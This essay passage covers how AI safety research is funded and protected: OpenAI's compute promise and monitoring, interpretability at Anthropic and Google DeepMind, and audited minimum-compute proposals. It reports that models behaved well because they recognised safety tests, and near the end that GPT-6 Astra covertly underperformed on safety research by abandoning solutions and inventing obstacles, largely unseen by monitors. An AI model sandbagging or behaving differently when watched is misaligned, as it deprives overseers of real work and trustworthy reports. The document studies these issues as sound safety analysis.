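OpenAI also promised the compute for a different purpose than monitoring. It was meant for research, which might fail and would be finished if it succeeded. Monitoring has to continue for as long as dangerous models are in use, and it produces research results only incidentally. It protects people from models that researchers have not managed to align, while the Superalignment team was trying to make models that would need less monitoring.

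But the monitoring has the security that the promise lacked, because OpenAI made it a condition of the work it covers. A manager who wants to train Astra with tools has to supply the compute for monitoring or forgo the training. The amount of compute also grows automatically with the amount of monitored work, as the laboratories' levy rises with their budgets. At the same time, the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and moved safety and alignment research into its new secure environments before other work. A few years earlier its safety researchers had been refused spare chips, so this was a real change in priorities, at least while everyone could see the danger.

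OpenAI's effort may not last. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought it looked genuine but told Axios that its strength and duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Even if it lasts, a rule that ties safety spending to dangerous models provides nothing for research that isn't needed for any current model.

The 2024 wording creates a further risk that OpenAI could count monitoring towards the promise, since monitoring is plainly a safety effort somewhere in the company. In the invented example, OpenAI has 27 units of compute in the fourth year, which began in July 2026. If it monitored 15 percent of that, the overhead would be 3 percent of the total, or 0.81 units. This would cover all four years of the promise, even if the promise meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year. On the least demanding reading, OpenAI would need to monitor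 less than 4 percent of its compute. It could then report in July 2027 that it had kept the promise, without having spent any more chip time on the problem for which it made it.

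## Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind without a guaranteed share

Interpretability research grew without a promise of compute like OpenAI's. The field went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have reserved a share of its resources for this research. The slow work still survived at Anthropic, while the researchers at DeepMind themselves gave up the field's most ambitious aim.

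### From neurons to circuits

A neural network computes its output by multiplying its input by millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so engineers can build a model that translates Welsh without knowing how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the method from the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets a high standard for such an explanation. It must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation.

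In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI came close to this for small parts of a network that sorts photographs. One neuron responded to cars. Its weights showed that it combined signals from earlier neurons that detected windows and wheels, and that it was activated by windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. They called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

A company had little reason to pay for more of this work. Explaining one circuit took skilled people a long time, and the network had thousands of neurons. Even so, it was far smaller than the language models OpenAI was beginning to sell. A full explanation might have come years after everyone stopped using the network, and most neurons might not have had a simple explanation.

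Olah helped found Anthropic in 2021, and the interpretability team there started again with language models of one or two layers, much too small to be useful. The team discovered components that find an earlier use of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a novel has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, such a component makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".

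### More features than neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to read. In 2022 Anthropic's team used toy networks to show one way this can happen, which they called superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if the features rarely occur together.

Suppose a network has only two numbers to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions chemistry and whether it is a poem. It can store them as three arrows on a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. If only the French feature is on, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a layer that turns negative numbers into zero gets all three right. If French and chemistry are both on, the arrows partly cancel and each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The network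 saves space but makes occasional mistakes, and anyone who looks at just one of the two numbers sees a mixture of all three features.

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal state as a short list of features. Let x be the state at one point in a text. The autoencoder computes the strengths of the features, f, and uses them to rebuild the state as x̂:

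f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, with a fixed length. Training chooses W, D, b and c to make this sum as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. The autoencoder might be able to rebuild a state with 3 features of total strength 4 and an error of 1, or with 30 features of total strength 10 and an error of 0.4. The choice depends on λ. At λ = 0.2 the totals are 1.8 and 2.4, so using 3 features gives the lower penalty. At λ = 0.05 they are 1.2 and 0.9, so using 30 does. The researcher picks λ, which is one reason to doubt that the features are the network's own units.

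Still, the method worked better than many people had expected. In October 2023 Anthropic's team split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Seven months later the team extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in several languages. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

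The features did not capture everything that mattered to a model's performance. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal states with an autoencoder's reconstructions from 16 million features, and performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

### Use before release

In March 2025 Anthropic's team traced chains of features through Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led it to answer Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

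The same month, Anthropic published a test of whether such tools could help find a hidden fault. One group trained a model to pursue a secret objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, their success cannot be attributed to interpretability alone.

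Interpretability became part of a release decision with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's researchers worried that the model behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. They recorded its internal states on texts that suggested a test and on similar texts that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction that roughly represented "this is a test". When they suppressed that direction and reran the safety tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Part of the good behaviour had therefore depended on the model recognising the tests, which the testers could not have established just by reading its answers.

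*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concluded that the field's methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements before many of the expected benefits could arrive. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al.) reports mounting concern that much of the field's work has had no practical impact, and proposes judging the research by whether it helps somebody outside the field make a decision.

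*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more favourable account of the field's usefulness. In 2013 two researchers used a method for visualising a network's internals to design an image classifier that was then the best available. More recently, the discovery of the copying components in small language models led to better designs for a rival type of network. These examples counter the complaint that interpretability is useless, but both are improvements in capability. That gives a company a commercial reason to fund the field and makes it harder to say how much of the field is safety research.

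### What sustained it at Anthropic

The people who controlled the money believed in the work. In an account that Contrary Research quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders as a group at OpenAI who thought that models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them good values. Olah was one of the founders, so interpretability had an advocate among them. DuPont's fundamental research had the same advantage once Stine joined the Executive Committee.

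In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was increasing its commitment to interpretability and aimed for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also expected it to bring a commercial advantage, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still listed the ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether people lose control of it.

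This support is likely to last as long as the founders stay. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave, and thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. An interpretability team that relies on the founders' enthusiasm would then have to persuade someone else to support its work.

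Interpretability also produced visible results every year or so. The Golden Gate Bridge model made the research famous, and between 2022 and 2024 the team went from studying toy networks to studying a model that Anthropic was selling. A manager who doubted that anyone would explain a whole network could still see progress. This is close to the early sign of success that Williams wanted for cancer drugs, which the theory of agency lacks. Anthropic's experience is therefore evidence that slow work with visible stages can do without a guaranteed share, but weaker evidence that all slow work can.

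Anthropic has not publicly committed to a minimum share of compute, money or staff for interpretability, or for safety research in general. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five aims, and the company intends to report on them every year. This public aim gives researchers a good argument for resources but doesn't guarantee them any.

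Anthropic delayed another slow programme that had no guaranteed share of resources. It had planned to finish the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects, which concern security rather than interpretability, by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September to free resources for a broader and nearer-term security goal. It expected the change to bring greater safety benefits, and doubted that one idea, isolated networks, would be feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. The decision may well have been right, but a guarantee for safety research as a whole would not have prevented it, because the resources went from slow safety work to quicker safety work.

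*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear fall in safety's share of Anthropic's 86 blog posts between 2021 and 2025. But an AI model sorted the posts by title alone, and the company may have started writing more about its products, so the fall is weak evidence of what its researchers were doing. Compute is a slightly better measure of research priorities.

### Six percent of research compute

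On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July. Anthropic wanted to show outsiders how fast AI development was moving and where its resources went. Days earlier, as Wheatley reported, Amodei had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and Anthropic expected its measurements to change if they agreed to one.

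The total excludes compute that serves customers. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the 6 percent also excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic therefore called the estimate conservative. It added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's whole effort on safety.

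These exclusions make relabelling harder, but they may also leave out some interpretability research. If a team studies how a model stores facts and the result improves both the model's honesty and accuracy, the chips the team used could fall outside the 6 percent. The figure also combines different kinds of safety research, so interpretability's share could be large or tiny.

Reports disagree about a second number, 12 percent. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety's share. If the first reading is right, AI-driven research used at most half of the research compute, since 12 percent of anything larger would exceed safety's 6 percent of the total. Anthropic would also have given safety a bigger share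 of the compute for AI-driven research than of the rest. That would be encouraging for slow work, because a ten-year programme may depend on AI labour to finish in time.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research and development took three quarters of that, and safety's six percent share in the July week was typical, safety research used about $450 million of compute in three months, compared with the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023. With total spending growing fourfold a year, safety's share could halve in a year while the amount doubled. That would benefit researchers who need a fixed number of chips, but leave those who need to keep up with the newest models short of compute.

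The share is also higher than the 1 to 2 percent that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received, although that figure was for one team. But Anthropic's estimate does not commit the company to the same share in later weeks. Anthropic allocates its compute from one pool, and Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns work to several types of chip across different cloud providers. Such software makes it easier to run an interpretability experiment on whatever hardware is free, but also to give that hardware to a customer. Anthropic did mention reserving resources for safety work, but EconoTimes notes that this was one example of what developers could do.

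### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind also gave the ambitious work substantial resources. In July 2024 Nanda's team released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for studying Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Training them took about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so the team was not obviously short of chips.

In March 2025 the team reported disappointing results from using the autoencoders to detect harmful requests. It compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. A probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the sum is high enough. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. The probe did better than the autoencoders, even on kinds of request missing from its training examples, and the team made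 autoencoders a lower priority.

In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chose problems that mattered for making advanced AI safe and that it could test on existing models. One example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing a single direction had worked better than more complex methods. If such a simple method could expose a model that behaved well because it recognised a test, safety researchers did not have to wait for a full theory of the network.

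Nanda had already lost confidence in such a theory. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda from the 80,000 Hours interview as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Nanda did not think researchers could realistically understand enough of the mess inside a network to give the robust guarantees some people wanted, but thought the field had already achieved other useful things.

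*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new rules, which are meant to reveal failure early. Each project needs a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real problem. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret, then score each method by how often it uncovers the secret. They start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent new ones only after those have failed. Curiosity-driven work is still allowed, but it has a time limit and must end in a proxy task.

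Manso's finding that explorers need prompt feedback supports much of this. But a time limit set in weeks is of little use for a question that takes years. A project can also fail every proxy task for a long time before it succeeds. Olah's circuits work would probably have done worse than simpler methods on any practical task in 2020.

### The replies

Leo Gao of OpenAI answered Nanda's team in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which rejected claims that the ambitious programme was dead. Gao argued that knowing a network's mechanism is most useful when its behaviour fits several explanations. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest can give identical answers. Researchers can look for a "this is a test" direction because they already suspect it exists, but a simple method may not find a motive nobody has thought to look for.

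Gao could also point to results from November 2025, when OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. The circuits they found for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow them from start to finish. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones with the same ability, which makes them impractical for products. Nanda's team doubts that the approach can explain a frontier model.

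*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects to the goal of the pragmatic work. It points out that full understanding might one day guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work only makes existing safety methods somewhat better. That is a fair description, but a very small chance of a guarantee may be worth less than a modest improvement now, particularly if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027.

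One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, went further and argued that the greatest breakthroughs would almost never have passed such a test. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, or limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. The history is right, but the argument has the same selection bias as judging DuPont by nylon, because it leaves out the many people who pursued deep theories with no clear use, most of whom are not famous.

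*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, makes a better point about incentives. Under the new rules, interpretability methods compete with methods that take less effort because they ignore the network's internals. Work survives if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The paper's example is a tool that translates a model's internal state into sentences. The sentences may be useful, but researchers cannot trace which part of the state produced them, and the tool can produce false ones. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of incentives, since scores on proxy tasks are much easier to measure than understanding.

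*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* draws on both camps. It argues, as the pragmatists do, that researchers need to test their ideas against real behaviour and data, but it proposes a method that could work for models in general. Researchers train one system to compress a model's internal state into a short list of concepts, and another to answer questions about the model from that list. They can then improve both systems by checking the answers. This could scale far better than having people read circuits one at a time, but researchers would have to trust two more networks.

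### A guarantee that the researchers might not have used

Commercial pressure may have influenced DeepMind's decision. Google sells AI models, and a team that works on today's models is more useful to it than one developing a theory that is ten years away. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cites safety researchers at DeepMind who said that getting resources or permission to publish was relatively hard. This is hearsay from a few acquaintances, but it is consistent with commercial pressure.

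The evidence for the team's own explanation is stronger. It had spent heavily on sparse autoencoders, tested them against a cheap alternative and published a result that reflected badly on its earlier work. Managers looking for an excuse to end the research would not have needed that experiment. The team also kept working on safety, with a shorter horizon, rather than moving to product development.

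A ring-fence for "interpretability" would have made no difference, because probes and steering are interpretability too, and researchers could have willingly moved to them within the same budget. A narrower guarantee, for the complete reverse-engineering of networks, would have paid researchers to continue work they no longer believed in. Most would presumably have left or relabelled their new projects as the old ones. Carothers had also stopped work on fibres by choice, and it took Bolton, who still believed in them, to restart it.

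Nanda's team might be wrong. It argued that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach, not that everyone should abandon the ambitious aim. But if every team follows that advice separately, the field could lose nearly all of its ambitious work, even though nobody recommended that. Gao's group is some protection against this. OpenAI published the group's work on sparse models 18 months after closing the Superalignment team, so ambitious work continued despite the end of a promise of compute at one company and the loss of supporters at another. A funder who wanted to preserve such work would do better to find the researchers who still believe in it, wherever they work, than to hold a team to a plan it has rejected.

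## Proposals for an audited minimum share, and for money held outside the companies

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan lists this call, along with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, as a forerunner of the minimum shares proposed in 2026. Anthropic's safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. To reach a third, the company would have to increase that share more than fivefold.

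Nobody could have enforced the call as it stood, because "ethical use" could cover a company's privacy lawyers and its spam filter. A company could get most of the way to a third by relabelling existing spending. The 2026 proposals count compute instead of money and bring in outside auditors to check the count. Their main aim is to slow capability research, and they give little attention to the difference between long-term and short-term safety work.

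### A quarter of the compute, in public

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested two minimum shares of compute that the American government could impose on AI companies: perhaps 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research. They developed the ideas in about a week and called them tentative. Bengio and colleagues wanted a similar share for safety, a third of the research budget, which is 25 percent of the total if research takes three quarters of it.

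The two minimums leave 5 percent for everything else. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's accounts, 7 percent of the compute is idle. That company could not meet both minimums even if it gave up capability research, unless the government left idle chips out of the total. The government could easily fix this, but it would have to decide whether idle chips count before the rule took effect, because companies would have a reason to argue about it afterwards.

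The auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the protected compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge what counts as safety research. A company would gain little by using that compute for capability research, because its competitors could read the results. Outsiders would also notice flagrant abuse.

Publication would also make drift easier to detect. A theorist at a university could read three years of a team's work and see that it had moved from its original question to testing chatbots. But the company would still choose the research, and it could fill the whole quarter with tests of current models, which use a lot of chips and are easy to write up. Publication is hardest for the slow work that only a company can do. A detailed study of its newest model's internals might reveal how the company built it, so the company would ask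 for an exception. If the auditors granted such exceptions freely, they would again have to judge what counts as safety research.

IFP prefers a conditional rule, because slowing AI could also delay economic growth and new medicines. Under this rule, somebody would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources into safety or into wider use of existing AI. This avoids spending money on a risk that never materializes, and it could work well for safety testing, which can use extra chips within days. But theorists funded only after a company had automated much of its research would start years too late.

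### From a log entry to an audit

In November 2026 the same group of researchers prioritized measurement over any particular limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that a company could evade almost any restriction by running the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching. An auditor must therefore verify that the visible chips are doing what the company reports and that no others are hidden.

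In Dean and Larsen's procedure, the company first logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours. For a research job, it records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It also records which AI agent started the job and which agents the job started, so an auditor can trace a chain of automated experiments. For a customer's job, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether that text is later used in training. It also keeps the conversation, unless it has agreed not to retain that customer's data.

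The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit. If a new chip does three times as much work as the standard one, 1,000 hours on it count as 3,000. This conversion would have helped settle how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received, since the team reportedly worked mostly on old chips.

AI systems and people next sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Capability research includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and using the company's own models to help with any of these. The company separately estimates how much compute sat idle in spare machines, broken machines or racks not yet in use.

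The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, its likely error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that are not capability research, picked at random with a probability proportional to the compute each one used. An outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety framework that California requires large AI developers to publish, and later move them into financial filings or another place where a false statement has serious legal consequences.

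The Dean and Larsen proposal would also limit capability research. The table shows their example of a company's compute before and after such a limit.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
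| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research's share falls by 45 points, of which 31 go to customers and 7 go to research with minimal effect on capabilities, the category that would include most protected safety research. A limit on capability research is therefore a weak guarantee for safety research. The company in the example could have left safety research at 4 percent, given those 7 points to customers, and still kept within the limit.

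The limit might help long-horizon research more by giving it time than by giving it compute. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay by a year the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and they expect a year to be too short unless stronger rules follow. Still, an extra year would help a theorist who uses almost no chips a great deal, whereas an extra 7 percent of the company's compute would not help at all.

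A government could also gain time by requiring a delay before companies use new models for their AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, judged a limit on compute to be about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and thought combining the two would be best if politics allowed it. Slow-moving safety research may need AI labour to finish in time, and if the delay applied to all research, theory groups would also have to wait for the models that are best at mathematics.

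### What a 6 percent error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a company under such a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. In their summary of the argument, they do not say what total the 6 percent is a share of. If that total is much larger than the safety share, the error could exceed the safety share itself.

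Suppose a company reports that 4 percent of its compute goes to research with minimal effect on capabilities. If the error is 6 percent of each reported figure, the true share is between 3.8 and 4.2 percent, a difference too small to matter. If it is 6 percent of the capability research in the first column of the table, the error is 3.8 points, nearly all of the reported safety share. If it is 6 percent of all compute, the true safety share could be zero. Dean and Larsen designed the audit to catch capability research that a company has hidden or misclassified, so one of the two larger errors seems more likely.

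An error of 6 points matters much less for a limit on capability research. A company that reported 19 percent and really used 25 would still have cut its capability research by more than half. The error also matters less for a large minimum share. If the minimum were 25 percent, a company could devote about 19 percent to safety research without being caught, which is still several times the share Anthropic appears to devote, but if the minimum were 5 percent, it could devote nothing. Auditors with this error could enforce something like the share that Bengio and colleagues wanted, but they could not reliably tell whether a company had kept to a share as small as today's.

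The random sample of projects would help reveal capability research labelled as harmless, provided someone could recognise it from a project's description. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If a twentieth did, the chance would be 79 percent.

Outsiders would learn almost nothing about theory from the same sample. A theory group that used a thousandth of this compute would have a 3 percent chance of appearing in any one report, so its absence would be weak evidence that the company had closed it. An auditor who cared about slow research would need a list of people and projects as well as a sample of chip-hours.

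Dean and Larsen warn that a company under pressure to meet a target may gradually misclassify capability research, or let useful work move to another company's computers, without planning to deceive anyone. They suggest that the company state explicitly that it is doing neither. Executives who have to sign such a statement will probably check whether it is true, and they might catch a mistake that an outside auditor would miss.

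### Three slow projects under the rules

Any minimum share depends on a definition, and Westover and Sheffield give criteria for a good one. Limiting the activities it classifies as capability work should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or rename their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also usually agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

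Counting everything a company does as capability work would satisfy all these conditions. Westover and Sheffield exempt some activities because they want companies to use the remaining compute for safety, and because serving outsiders spreads the power and knowledge that come with strong models. They accept that the exemption for narrow safety work might be too hard to police, and say a regulator could then remove it. Removing it would be a serious problem for safety research, because under a 19 percent limit, safety and capability researchers would have to compete for the same 19 percent.

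A hypothetical company with three slow projects shows how the rules would work even with the exemption in place. A theory group uses 0.01 percent of the company's compute trying to define the conditions under which a system would let people switch it off. An interpretability team uses 1 percent trying to map the whole of a large model. A third team is developing a training method that keeps models from learning to deceive people, and it uses 3 percent because it has to train many models to find out whether the method works. The company's true safety share is 4.01 percent.

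The theory paper uses so little compute that Westover and Sheffield would treat it as negligible, so its classification hardly matters. The theorists can continue under any limit, but they gain nothing from a minimum share. This could change if they began using thousands of AI agents to search for proofs. They would then use enough compute to need protection, and the auditor would need to know whether the agents were proving theorems about shutdown or finding faster algorithms.

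The interpretability run is harder to classify. Mapping a model does not make it more capable, but the map can help engineers design a better model, as has happened before. The run could therefore count as capability compute under Dean and Larsen's strict definition, and a cautious auditor applying Westover and Sheffield's rules might not exempt it either. Whether this 1 percent counts could depend on how the team describes the run's purpose, and the rules should guard against that kind of reframing.

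The new training method would almost certainly count as capability research, because the team runs experiments on algorithms and trains models, and a model that does not deceive its users is a better product. The company's official safety share is 0.01 percent if only the theory paper qualifies, and 1.01 percent if the interpretability run also does.

The rule is strict because a company could otherwise exempt almost any training run by saying that it might make models more honest. But the rule also gives the company a reason to stop the training project, which uses compute that capability researchers want and earns no credit towards the safety minimum. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) dealt with a similar problem in laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. They wanted accounting rules that leave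 companies little room for manipulation without discouraging responsible work to reduce risk. These aims conflict for a project like the new training method.

A separate allowance might be better than either classification. A regulator could let a company spend, say, 3 percent of its compute on training methods for safety without counting it towards the limit, provided the company published the results. A company that abused the allowance would then gain at most that 3 percent.

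### Who should pay for more safety research

None of these rules settles whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. To answer this, Gan built a model of an AI company that starts by putting 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If nothing changes, the company goes from AI that can replace programmers to AI that beats top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of permanent loss of human control over AI along the way. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also ran the model with 25 percent.

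Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is the safety share, in percent, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ √(s / 5).

The first half stands for what the company learns without dedicated compute, for example by watching how its models behave in use. The formula gives 1 at a share of 5 percent, 1.37 at 15 percent, and 1.62 at 25 percent, so five times the compute produces about 60 percent more learning.

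Gan makes an optimistic assumption about how much this learning achieves, setting its strength so that pausing capability progress for a year at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that a year of learning at the 5 percent share removes almost two thirds of the later danger. If safety research is much less productive than that, a bigger safety share would help less.

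Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces customers' services immediately but doesn't change the pace of progress. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability. It also prolongs the time spent at each dangerous level, but in the baseline the benefit of the extra research time outweighs this, and a point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point from customers. The slowdown is fairly small, as a company that halves its capability share finishes 4.1 months late.

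Customers still lose some service in the second case, because they have to wait for the better models and for the chips that capability researchers will no longer need. If all those chips can serve customers as soon as the work is finished, customers lose a lot by waiting, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger per unit of service lost. If none of the chips can, customers lose little by waiting, and taking compute from capability research removes about a third more. The two options remove the same amount of danger per unit of service lost if customers end up with 63.5 percent of the compute.

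Gan's main result, that compute for safety research should come from customers' share, assumes that half of the company's compute goes to capability research. The result changes if that proportion is above 64 percent. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. With those figures, Gan finds that the compute should come from capability research, even if customers could use every chip that capability research released. This second finding is more useful for a real rule, since Dean and Larsen's example also has 64 percent going to capability research.

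Gan then allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. This permits a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, almost three times the original. If the company uses more of the safety compute early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case. Early use is better because knowledge protects against all the danger that follows it. The exception is when safety research will become much more productive later, which fits the Superalignment team's plan to build an automated researcher and then run it on a vast scale.

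### A share that nobody has to adjust

Regulators would have to set a minimum share before they knew how well safety research worked. Gan tests how much worse they would do because of this. In the test, a regulator picks the constant split of compute whose worst shortfall is smallest across several possible versions of the technology. Gan compares this with the constant split the regulator would pick if it knew which version was true. The difference is small as long as safety work does not also advance capability.

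If safety work advances capability, the regulator's ignorance matters more. A larger safety share would then also speed up progress, changing the rule's burden on customers and therefore how large a share the regulator can reasonably require. Strict definitions like Dean and Larsen's would reduce this problem by keeping work that advances capability out of the protected share. Ring-fencing a constant share would then be fairly safe, but the invented company's new training method would remain outside that share.

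This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple rule, but it rests on strong assumptions. Gan's model has one company, with no aims of its own, and a regulator that can see how the company uses every chip and can enforce the split. The model represents rivals only by a rule that no milestone may come more than 12 months late. The danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, and in the baseline, safety knowledge never goes out of date. Gan also compares only constant splits, so the result does not show that a constant share is as good as one that regulators change as they learn.

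The model also favours percentages over fixed amounts by assuming that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not its quantity. Suppose a company keeps its safety chip-hours constant while its total compute doubles every six months. After 18 months the safety share has fallen from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and by Gan's formula the rate of learning has fallen by about a third, even though the researchers can run as many experiments as before. That may be right for experiments that have to keep up with the newest models, but it is plainly wrong for theoretical work. The model therefore cannot show that a share protects theory better than a fixed sum would.

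Gan also treats slow and quick safety work alike, assuming that all of it adds to one stock of knowledge month by month and that every addition reduces the danger immediately. But a ten-year programme may contribute nothing until it is complete.

The formula can still give a rough estimate of how much learning is lost by protecting slow work inside the safety share. Suppose a company with a 5 percent safety share reserves a fifth of it for research that will produce nothing within the 18 months. The other safety research then has 4 percent of all compute, and the rate of learning falls by only about 5 percent. If the period turns out to be much longer than 18 months, the company has a head start on the slow questions. That protection is worth the small loss if Gan's guess about diminishing returns is roughly right, but nobody has measured whether it is.

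### Equal compute, unequal effort

Gan's formula also counts every chip-hour of safety research equally, whoever directs it. AI systems now do a growing part of that research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capability research. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capability description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

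If results grew in proportion to compute, a safety team using this model would need 60 percent more chips to get as much done as a capability team. A guaranteed quarter of a company's compute would then produce as much safety research as about 16 percent would if the model worked normally. The auditor would still find the promised number of chips running safety jobs and report that the company had kept its promise.

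The gap probably varies across safety research. OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts, for example about tasks that involve teaching models to evade monitoring, and thought that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. Proving a theorem about shutdown may raise no such doubts, in which case a theory group would lose nothing. But a model with goals of its own might have more reason to obstruct that work than any other. OpenAI's experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

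Slow research would suffer most from this sort of failure. OpenAI could measure the gap because its tasks had gradable items. In a long theoretical programme, nobody knows what the right answer looks like, so a team might take years to realise its AI researchers had been steering it away from good ideas. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour even on short tasks.

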